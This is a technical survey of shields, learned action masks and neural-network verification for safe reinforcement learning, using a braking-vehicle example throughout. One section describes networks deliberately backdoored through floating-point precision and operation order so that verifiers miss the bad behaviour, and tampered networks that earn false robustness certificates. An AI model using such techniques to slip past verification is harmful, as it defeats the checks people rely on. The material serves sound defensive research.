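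Leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, can make a model much smaller, but the developer must identify those variables correctly. For example, a vehicle model that omits road conditions would be smaller, but its shield would be wrong on ice.

A common approach to continuous variables is to divide their ranges into cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) runs the deletion algorithm on cells instead of states. A cell survives if some action leads from every point in it only to surviving cells. This is sound but makes the shield stricter than necessary. If the vehicle's distance is continuous and each cell covers 5 units, the algorithm accepts speed 4 only at distances of 15 or more, although 6 would be enough. Smaller cells make the shield less strict, but the algorithm then has more cells to check.

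Choosing better variables can also reduce the number of cells, and *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports large reductions from doing so. A bouncing ball, for example, can be described by its energy instead of its height. For the vehicle, a good variable is the distance left over after the hardest possible braking, d − v(v − 1)/2. Braking this hard doesn't change the value, so a grid with a cell edge at 0 gives the exact safe set however large the cells are.

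The grid method's guarantee requires knowing every cell that an action can lead to. For complicated systems no algorithm can always determine this, so Uppaal Coshy simulates a few points in each cell and records where they end up, which can miss rare outcomes. With three starting points per cell and 20 simulations of each, a brake failure with a probability of 1% would not appear in any simulation 55% of the time, and the shield would treat the brakes in that cell as reliable. Brorholt and colleagues therefore test the finished shield, which gives the same kind of evidence as a test of a learned mask that finds no violations. For a ball that a player has to keep bouncing, 10,000 simulated runs without a violation gave an upper limit of 0.053% on the probability of a violation per run, at 99% confidence.

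### Checking that an action always remains

Some shields for continuous systems search at each step for an action that satisfies written rules. The rules may conflict in some states and leave no acceptable action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for such states before deployment. They treat the sensor readings and the shield's memory as moves by an opponent, and use a solver to determine whether the shield has an acceptable response to each one. This property, *realizability*, corresponds to the choice condition for masks.

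The robot had to avoid obstacles and could not repeat a recent action in the same place, which stopped it from going in circles. With a memory of 100 steps and a fine division of the possible actions, the shield always found an allowed action in 500 test episodes. The solver nevertheless proved that in some situations no action is allowed. By the formula for tests without failures, 500 episodes only limit the rate of such failures to about 0.6%.

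With rules that had passed the check, the obstacle shield eliminated collisions for four trained agents, which had collided in 1% to 4% of runs without it. An agent without access to the distance sensors collided in 78% of runs when unshielded, and still collided in about 1% with a shield that also included the rule against repetition. Kim and colleagues attribute these remaining collisions to the sensors' incomplete view, whereas the proof had assumed that the readings showed every relevant obstacle. They suggest adding more sensors.

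### Compressing a shield

A shield stored as a table can be too large for a small onboard computer. Brorholt and colleagues convert it into a decision tree, which finds the permitted actions by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the speed is below 3. Their algorithm merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger rectangles.

| System | Time to compute the shield | Cells | Rectangles after merging |
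|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 seconds | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 seconds | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 seconds | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 seconds | 168 | 24 |

The tree gives the same answer as the table in every cell, so any proof about the table also holds for the tree. In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) let the tree differ from the original strategy in ways that preserve the safety guarantee, which can make the tree even smaller.

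A neural network trained to imitate the table has no such guarantee. The vehicle's learned mask, with its three errors, could easily have been produced this way. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the reverse case, where a proof about a simple program extracted from a network doesn't apply to the network. In both cases, the developer has to verify the network separately.

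This check is easier than usual for a compressed shield because the original shield serves as the specification that is otherwise missing. If the original is a small table, a loop can compare every entry with the network's output. If it consists of rectangles, a verifier can check, for each rectangle, whether the network permits an action that the original forbids there. Even the largest shield in the table above would need only a few thousand queries per action, each with two continuous inputs, which current tools can easily handle.

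### Choosing between a shield and a learned mask

For a system with a few variables and well-understood dynamics, computing the shield is clearly better than learning it. A computed shield covers every state in the model, needs no training examples and has no false allows unless the model or the software is wrong. It is also fast. Even the slowest shield in Heck and colleagues' prototype handled about 700 queries per second. Most of the work is in building the model, which Pranger and Könighofer call "a formidable challenge".

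A learned mask makes more sense when there are too many variables to list every state, or when the input is a camera image. A shield can guarantee that the vehicle never enters a state marked as a collision, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A network can take the image directly as input, but it doesn't come with a proof that covers every image.

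Verifying a learned mask also requires a model of the environment, and a brake failure missing from that model invalidates the proof. Dependence on a model is therefore no reason to prefer a learned mask over a computed one if the learned mask will be verified. An unverified mask trained on real driving might have learned to keep a larger distance because the brakes sometimes failed in the data, but the only evidence for its safety would be a measured violation rate.

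## Guarantees for part of the state space

A proof over the whole declared state set can fail because the mask has errors or because the verifier runs out of time, but the mask may still be correct on much of the set. The vehicle's learned mask is correct for 282 of the 285 state-action pairs in K and fails verification because of the other three. A developer can still use such a mask by identifying the states where it is correct and letting something else decide in the rest.

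### Measuring the violating part

A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample, so a network with one small flaw gets the same verdict as one that is wrong almost everywhere. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) instead measure how much of a region violates the property. Their exact method is a form of branch and bound that uses a verifier to check whether each region contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If a region contains both, the method halves it and checks each half. Otherwise it needs no further splitting. The *violating volume* is the total size of the regions that contain only violations.

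This took over three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and with five inputs it didn't finish within 24 hours. Counting solutions is generally harder than finding one, and the class of such counting problems is called #P ("sharp P"). The construction that turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network gives each solution exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions. Exact counting is therefore *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. Even a rough count is hard to guarantee, because an answer within a constant factor of the truth would have to distinguish zero from one, which settles whether the puzzle has a solution.

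The same paper offers a randomized method, CountingProVe, which splits the region so that about half of the violations found by sampling fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until exact counting is quick. After s splits, it multiplies the violating volume in the remaining region by 2^s, which gives the right answer on average. Reducing the result slightly and taking the lowest of 350 repetitions gives a lower limit that is correct with a probability above 99%. Applying the method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit on the violating share. For one ACAS Xu network, four hours of computation put the share of inputs that violate the second property between 2.35% and 5.22%.

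### Locating it

A developer who wants to exclude the inputs that cause violations also needs to know where they are. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares methods that compute a set of inputs as a list of regions. The table gives average results for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where the task was to find all inputs for which a particular piece of advice scores highest. The region counts come from the original experiments, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*.

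| Method | Time | Share of the set found | Wrongly included | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 6,352 seconds | 100% | 0% | 131 |
| PREMAP | 12.8 seconds | 90.8% | 0% | 15 |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 seconds | 90.48% | 0.02% | 122 |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 seconds | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 |

PREMAP uses linear bounds and includes a region only if the bounds prove that all of it belongs to the set. The last two methods rely on samples. RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on random inputs, collects the boxes that seem to lie entirely in the set, and tests each box with fresh samples unless it already contains enough samples. Without this test, a box could be accepted just because few of the original samples fell into it. On two of three control tasks, skipping the test raised the error from 0.3% to about 3.5%.

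Giving up the proof saves less time than the first row suggests, because PREMAP is also about 500 times as fast as exact enumeration and makes no errors. The gap between PREMAP and RF-ProVe is wider on harder tasks. In a task where one aircraft must rejoin another in formation, PREMAP found 78.7% of the set in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe found 90.08% in 66 seconds.

To build a fence, the developer should list the states where the mask is right rather than those where it is wrong. If a list included only 90% of the violating states, the agent would act freely in the other 10%. An incomplete list of safe regions only makes the fence restrict the agent in more states than necessary.

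### What a sampled guarantee means

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced ε-ProVe in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. It works as follows:

1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the region and run the network on each.
2. If all of them satisfy the property, mark the region as safe. If all of them violate it, mark the region as unsafe.
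3. Otherwise, halve the region and repeat for each half, down to a minimum size. Regions that are still mixed at that size don't count as safe.

If more than a fraction 1 − R of a region violates the property, the probability that n random samples all miss the violations is below R^n, by the same reasoning that gave the limit for a clean test. For R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, this is about 1 in 40 million. In a run that tests 10,000 regions, the probability of at least one such miss is at most 10,000 times that, or about 1 in 4,000.

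The guarantee is therefore that, with at least 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each region marked as safe violates the property, so such a region may still contain violations. As with the confidence limit for a clean test, the 99.9% is a probability over the random draw of samples, not the probability that the network is safe. The 0.5% is a share of all possible inputs in the region, counted equally regardless of how often the agent encounters them.

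### Why a small violating volume can cause many crashes

Suppose the vehicle's road is 2,000 units long instead of 20. The learned mask still makes three errors, about 0.01% of the state-action pairs in K. A sample of 3,500 random pairs misses all three 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe then marks the whole road as safe. Its guarantee is correct, since 0.01% is far below the 0.5% limit. But a vehicle that always takes the highest permitted speed covers 4 units per step on most of the road. From one in four starting distances, it reaches distance 9, where the mask wrongly lets it keep speed 4, and it crashes.

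Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give a formula that connects the two quantities. If at most a share ρ of the certified volume μ violates the property, then

violation rate per decision ≤ ρ · D · μ

where D measures how unevenly the agent's decisions are spread over the possible inputs. It is 1 if the agent meets all inputs equally often, and at least 100 if the agent spends all its time in one hundredth of the volume. With D = 100, a ρ of 0.5% is compatible with violations in up to half of all decisions. Like a violation rate, D can change when developers retrain the policy.

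### Verification-guided shielding

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine a partial proof with a shield. They apply the method to an agent's policy, but it works equally well for a learned mask:

1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that may not be.
2. A sound and complete verifier checks each region that is probably safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region moves to the unproved group.
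3. A clustering algorithm merges the unproved regions into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions can include some proved states, which costs time but not safety.
4. An optional step rewrites the unproved regions as a shorter logical formula.
5. While the agent runs, a program checks at each step which group the current input belongs to. In a proved region the network's action goes ahead. In an unproved region the shield checks the action and replaces it if necessary.

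The second step turns sampled guarantees into proofs. In Particle World, a simple navigation task with eight inputs, this step took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent, while the first took four to eight minutes.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two tasks. The five best in Particle World had no collisions in 100 test runs, but the verifier found unsafe behaviour in all five. When the shield checked every decision, it changed only 5% to 11% of them, so most of the checking was unnecessary. The next table compares this full shield with the verification-guided one, with slowdown measured as computing time relative to the agent without a shield.

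| Task | Slowdown, full shield | Share of steps with guided shield active | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The saving is real, but the evidence for safety is limited in two ways. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for Mapless Navigation, so those results rest on sampling alone. Their queries also typically count an unsafe action as a violation only if its score exceeds the others by a set margin, so the agent could still take an unsafe action in a proved region if its score is highest by less than that margin.

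### Fencing off the vehicle's errors

The learned mask is wrong only at distance 9 and speeds 3 and 4. The developer can override the mask in these two states with a fallback controller that always brakes. In the other 93 states of K, a verifier can prove that every action the mask permits leads back into K. In the two overridden states, braking leads from speed 3 to distance 7 and speed 2, and from speed 4 to distance 6 and speed 3, both of which are in K. Closure therefore holds throughout K, and the vehicle never crashes, whatever policy it follows.

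The fenced mask permits 254 state-action pairs, only one fewer than the exact mask. At distance 9 and speed 3, the vehicle could safely keep its speed, but the fence makes it brake.

A less precise verifier would need a larger fence. If it could settle distances only in blocks of five, the developer would have to fence off distances 5 to 9 at speeds 3 and 4. This fence covers nine states of K, and braking in all of them rules out four safe actions. The vehicle would be just as safe but slightly slower. If the fallback were the exact mask instead of automatic braking, neither fence would rule out any safe action.

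### A small safety module for a large model

Robots increasingly use large models that take camera images and spoken or written instructions, and these models are far too big to verify. FEARL, the system in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, splits the robot's policy in two. A large model reduces the images and instructions to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and the readings of a few safety sensors, and chooses the action. The verifier examines only the small network and checks the safety rules for every list the large model could produce, so the check also covers cases where the large model misreads an image or instruction.

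Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation. The third uses SmolVLA, an existing model for controlling robots from images and language.

| Task | Certified volume | Actions overridden | Violations without / with shield | Success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
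| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% / 0.0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% / 0.0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

The certified volume is a poor predictor of how much the shield interferes. The SmolVLA version has a larger certified volume than the custom one, yet the shield overrode its actions nine times as often. Overriding about one action in 90 lowered the SmolVLA version's success rate by 12 percentage points. An episode can last 500 steps, so a few overrides may keep the robot from reaching its goal.

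The certificates come from ε-ProVe without a verifier's proof, and the indoor task shows how little a limit on volume can mean. The safety sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along 11 rays, each from 0 to 3 metres. Five rules forbid certain actions when two or three neighbouring rays all read at most 0.2 metres. Together these conditions cover less than 1% of the sensor volume. An error of 0.5% in a certified volume of 78.9% is about 0.39% of the total. Taken alone, that limit would allow the network to break the rules in 40% of the volume where they apply. (ε-ProVe's limit holds for each region separately, so it is stricter wherever the tool has divided the volume finely.)

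The zero violations are encouraging but come from few episodes. Corsi and colleagues used 100 test episodes and averaged the results over three trained versions. Even 300 episodes without a violation would only put an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate, not far below the 1.3% measured for the custom indoor model without a shield.

The paper also reports running a version of the indoor policy on a real robot for 18 episodes. With the shield, the robot had no collisions, and without it, 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1% either way. This is good evidence that the shield helps, although 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%. The certificate for this robot is much weaker than stated. The paper gives an error of at most 0.5% with 97.6% confidence, based on 100 samples per region. By the formula above, a region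 with 0.5% violations passes a test of 100 samples 61% of the time. At 97.6% confidence, the lowest error bound that 100 samples can support is about 3.7%, even for a single region.

### What the fallback and the region test have to do

The method is safe only if its fallback has a safe action in every unproved state. FEARL's indoor rules don't guarantee this. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. If its sensor is 15 centimetres from a flat wall straight ahead, the rays to the left rule out turning left, those to the right rule out turning right, and both rule out driving forward, so no action remains. The robot may be too wide to get that close, but that needs proof. The fallback therefore has to meet the choice condition, and the solver check by Kim and colleagues described earlier is designed to find states where that condition fails.

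The fallback must also keep the system in the same invariant set that the proof for the network uses. Otherwise the network could hand over control in a state that is safe under its proof but from which the fallback can't recover. If the emergency brake took two steps to reduce the speed by 1, the vehicle at distance 9 with speed 4 would crash, even though that state is in K.

Checking which region the state is in saves time only if the check is faster than the shield. Particle World had about 60,000 unproved regions, and comparing each input with all of them would have used up much of the time saved, so Corsi and colleagues merged regions. They also tried the shorter logical formula, but it was slightly slower than the list of regions, so they left it out of the timings. Another option is to store the sequence of splits that produced the regions. A program can then find the right region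 with one comparison per split, or about 20 if the tool splits at most 20 times.

Training can reduce the number of states that need the fallback. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of the violating region by sampling and uses the estimate as a penalty while the agent learns. The paper reports that these agents entered fewer unsafe states and performed better than agents trained with existing methods.

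### Networks with memory

All these methods assume that the network's output depends only on its current input. The output of a *recurrent* network also depends on its *hidden state*, a list of numbers it carries from one step to the next. The hidden state helps when a single reading isn't enough. For example, a vehicle that measures only distance can work out its speed by comparing the current reading with the previous one.

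A proof has to treat the network's hidden state as part of the system's state. K has to describe which hidden states can occur with which distances and speeds, and closure has to cover how the network updates its memory. A mask with 12 hidden numbers would raise the number of state variables from two to 14, while the certificates that Yang and colleagues proved cover at most six. Most combinations of hidden numbers never occur, because no sequence of readings produces them, so a verifier that allows any values within a range will report counterexamples that can't happen.

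*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) introduces RNN-ProVe, a method that tries to filter out the impossible combinations. It records the hidden states that occur during training and trains a second network to recognize which ones are possible in a given situation. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those that this filter accepts, and measures how often the policy chooses a forbidden action. The table shows the results for an agent avoiding obstacles on a grid. The exact calculation uses the same learned filter.

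| Grid | Hidden numbers | Exact calculation | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 seconds | 1.42% | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | unfinished after 45 minutes | 0.79% | 4.94% |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds each time. The last column shows how misleading the results are without a filter. For the largest grid, Marzari and Marchesini state a maximum error of 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so by their figures the true share could be over 3%.

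That error limit also depends on the filter more than the calculation allows for. The calculation adds the filter's overall error rate, which is 1.64% on the largest grid, but the filter accepted only about 13% of the random hidden states. If the filter also makes mistakes on 1.64% of those samples, wrongly accepted states could be as much as 13% of the accepted states. The filter may also reject possible hidden states that never came up in training, which a safety check should include.

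A designer who needs a proof can often avoid a hidden state by storing the last few positions explicitly, as the shields by Cano and colleagues do. A verifier can treat these positions as ordinary inputs because the environment model determines which positions can follow one another.

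## Why a proved mask can still fail in the running system

A proof applies to the mask as a formula, but the vehicle runs the mask as a program on a chip, with sensor readings as input. Even with a correct environment model, the mask can fail if the program's output differs from the formula's, if the verifier's result is wrong, or if a sensor reading is wrong.

### Rounding and the order of operations

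Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. Almost every operation can add a small error, and the total error depends on the order of the operations.

This can break even the vehicle's exact mask. Suppose one unit of distance is 0.1 metres and the program calculates in metres. At distance 6 with speed 4, the vehicle has 0.6 metres left and braking is the only safe action. It will cover 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres and stop right at the wall. The program subtracts these three numbers from 0.6 and permits braking if the result is at least 0. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order:

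0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0

0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 ≈ −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷

With the second order, the program forbids every action, including braking. The running program therefore fails the choice condition, even though the exact mask provably meets it.

Developers often don't control this order. Szász and colleagues explain that it depends on the hardware, the software libraries and the *batch size*, the number of inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can change between runs.

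### Networks built to deceive verifiers

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if the bounds it computes hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. To show that theoretical soundness isn't enough, they hid backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits.

One backdoor depends on a unit that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 with 64-bit floating-point numbers but 0 with 32-bit ones, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. This difference switches the network between normal and wrong answers. One version was right on 98.11% of test images at 64 bits and 0.11% at 32 bits. Other backdoors respond to the order in which numbers are added. One of these had 0.11% accuracy when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

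They then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the altered networks. Every verifier caught the easiest order-based backdoor but missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based one. (The hardest one never activated in the eight environments they tried, although some possible order of operations would activate it.) Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still be analyzing a different function from the one that runs.

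### Rounding in ordinary networks

Someone has to choose the weights deliberately to create these backdoors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compared ordinary networks with tampered ones, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier calculates an upper limit on how fast a network's outputs can change, and certifies an image if, under that limit, no change up to a given size can alter its classification.

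For three ordinary networks running at 32 bits, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds away small differences between numbers that large. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found an image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. Similar tampering with the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

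Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, provide further evidence that ordinary networks are mostly unaffected. They translated networks from the verification competition into C programs and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property.

Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a mask the developer trained, except in states very close to the threshold between permitting and forbidding an action. A proof has to cover those states too, including the one with the vehicle at distance 6. If the weights come from an untrusted supplier, the risk is much greater, and a proof in exact arithmetic offers little protection.

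### Margins and their cost

A developer can allow for rounding by leaving a margin around the threshold. Suppose that the mask permits actions with a score of at least 0, and that in every state the program's score differs from the exact score by at most η. The verifier then has to prove two slightly stronger conditions:

- *Closure*: every action that could lead out of K has an exact score below −η.
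- *Choice*: in every state of K, some action has an exact score of at least η.

This is easy for the vehicle because its exact scores are whole numbers of units. The program can permit every action that scores above −0.5, so every exact score is at least half a unit from the threshold. In a continuous system the scores have no such gap, so the network has to be stricter than exact arithmetic requires.

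Murray calculates a limit like η for each network and subtracts it before issuing a certificate. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for four of his six networks. The last column uses a tighter limit, which he got by also running each network at higher precision to measure part of the rounding error.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | With 32-bit rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
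| Clothing images | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Handwritten characters (47 classes) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The effect is modest except on the photographs. It disappears with 64-bit numbers, so a small mask can avoid most of the problem by running at higher precision.

Another remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use and which should never decrease as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Tools for verifying C programs can find such errors, but they do poorly on whole networks. On 912 programs with known answers, eight tools were correct 11% of the time on average and wrong 3% of the time. The benchmark includes 296 properties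 of control networks with four to eight inputs and two layers of 64 to 256 units, about the size of a small learned mask. One tool, CBMC, settled 80 of these, and the other seven settled none. CBMC also reported 121 nonexistent faults elsewhere in the benchmark.

Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations. Bound propagation is sound for the running program if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. The developer then has to keep the hardware, libraries and batch size unchanged. If the mask has few possible inputs, it is simpler to run the installed program on all of them, which takes 315 runs for the vehicle. Rounding the state to a grid, as Bak and Tran do, makes this possible for some continuous systems too.

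### The exported file

Developers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this step can change the network. Some exporters record only the operations performed in one run, so they miss any branch that the run didn't take. The two programs may also handle image borders or input scaling differently. The verifier can then correctly prove a property of a network that differs from the deployed one. Deploying the exported file instead of the original removes part of this risk.

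### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues penalized eight of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Penalties | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | text classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | text classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | text classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | distorted digits (7) |
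| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | hidden counterexamples (1) |

Only a false proof is dangerous for a mask, but these counts combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs by an unknown amount. Agate, an early version that its developer calls a work in progress, earned no points for counterexamples. Its 661 penalties on the text classifiers nearly match the 662 false properties there. It may have wrongly reported these properties as proved, or it may have recognized the violations but failed to supply valid counterexamples.

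The counts can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points.

SoundnessBench tests neural network verifiers with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, correctly settled 59 of the 60 queries and received its only penalty on the remaining one. Vibecheck settled 53 without a penalty, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties. CORA found no counterexamples but received no penalties, because it did not settle those queries.

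Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. The learned mask's score at distance 9 and speed 4 is exactly 0, so a tiny error decides whether a tool finds a false allow. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed software version. If the output misses the forbidden range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They describe the rule as a compromise because their own run also rounds. A developer who gets a borderline result like this should widen the margin.

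### Certificates for proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier can make a proof checkable too by outputting a *proof certificate*, a record that a much simpler program can confirm.

Take the claim that the vehicle's learned mask has no false allow at distances of 10 or more. The proof splits on the new speed v'. If v' is at least 3, all three ReLU units are active and the exact score is d − 4v' + 6. A false allow requires this score to be negative, and since it is a whole number, it must be at most −1. The state would have to satisfy three constraints:

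−d ≤ −10

d − 4v' ≤ −7

v' ≤ 4

The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 4. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. The left sides cancel to 0, and the right sides add up to −10 − 7 + 16 = −1. No state can make 0 ≤ −1 true, so no false allow exists in this case. If v' is at most 3, the two masks have the same score, which can't be both at least 0 and at most −1. The multipliers 1 and 1 prove this.

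The same method works for any set of linear constraints Ax ≤ b. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what the checker has to confirm about the multipliers λ:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0

The checker doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, but it must also confirm that the constraints describe the network and that the cases cover the whole region. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions so that the checker can work without rounding.

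*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that certificates can be very large, because their size depends heavily on how many cases the verifier had to split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks them by removing steps that aren't needed to reach the contradiction. For example, if the vehicle's region began at distance 12, the sum on the right would be −3. Even the looser limit v' ≤ 4.5 would then give −1, so the proof could drop any steps that established the tighter limit.

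This method cut the average proof on the aircraft networks from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000. Across six benchmarks, proofs became 37% to 82% smaller and checking took up to 88% less time. But Marabou, the verifier that produces these proofs, is much slower than the leading tools. Given up to five hours per query, all the versions compared settled 121 of 180 aircraft queries, while the best competition tools need under two minutes per query. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

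### Proving the checker correct

A checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating point. Still, a checker is simple enough that researchers can prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network verification that has been proved correct, and describes a direct proof of a full verifier as close to infeasible.

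TorchLean, by George and colleagues, defines the network, its arithmetic and bound propagation in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A theorem and the program therefore refer to the same object. On 30 queries about a digit classifier, the Lean version proved 6. An outside program with a stronger method reported proving 13, but TorchLean accepts such results only after checking the certificates itself.

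The Lean results on these queries still depend on an unproved script that translates the network file and on the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's core can't reason about. TorchLean also includes a full definition of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, which is more trustworthy but much slower. One step in refining a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic.

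A verified checker also guarantees only what its theorem covers. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier that calculates with exact fractions, but it still issued false certificates for Murray's tampered networks because its theorem assumes that the networks run in exact arithmetic too. Murray proved his corrected theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier he ran is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

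### Wrong sensor readings

Suppose the vehicle is at distance 9 with speed 3, and its sensor reads 10. The exact mask permits acceleration to speed 4 because the reading meets the required distance. If the vehicle accelerates, it ends up at distance 5 with speed 4 and can no longer stop in time. With this sensor, the exact mask makes the same fatal error as the learned mask.

To cover such errors, the proof has to distinguish the true distance d from the reading y. If the sensor is never wrong by more than e, closure becomes:

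for every state in K, every y with |y − d| ≤ e and every action permitted at y, the next state lies in K

The choice condition must also hold for every such y. A verifier can treat y as another input with the linear constraints d − e ≤ y ≤ d + e.

The mask can be repaired by subtracting e from every reading and always permitting braking. With e = 1, the vehicle may then have speed 4 only if the sensor reads at least 11, so the true distance is at least 10. The subtraction prevents false allows, but alone it would break the choice condition. At distance 6 with speed 4, a correct reading of 6 would count as 5, and the mask would forbid even braking. Always permitting braking is safe because braking from any state in K leads back into K. Both conditions then hold for the same set K as before. The vehicle loses some speed, because a sensor that reads one unit too low keeps it from speed 4 until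 the true distance is 12.

Speed readings need the same treatment. If the vehicle at distance 9 has speed 3 but the sensor reads 2, the mask permits acceleration because it calculates a new speed of 3.

The error bound e also has to hold for every reading, and a sensor stuck at 20 breaks any useful bound. The program can detect some of these failures by checking that the change in the readings is within 2e of the distance travelled. With e = 1 and correct speed readings, a stuck sensor fails this check after one step at speed 3 and after three steps at speed 1. The developer still has to prove that the vehicle can stop after the program detects the fault.

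### Why camera images are harder

A developer can describe a distance sensor's error with a single number, but for a camera they have to specify every picture it could take in each state, as with the handwritten digits in Visual Sudoku.

MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, shows how little a precise description covers. It uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 queries. But a typical query covers camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre of forward motion would take 50,000 such queries, and the result would apply to one room with fixed lighting and furniture.

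Another approach uses a second network to generate the pictures. In a benchmark with distorted digits, the designers attached such a generator to the classifier, so the verifier only has to consider the generator's few inputs. Six tools settled all 72 queries. These proofs cover only distortions the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that it can produce every distortion a camera might.

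For a vehicle that must never hit a wall, it is therefore much more practical to add a distance sensor with a known error bound and verify a mask that uses its reading.

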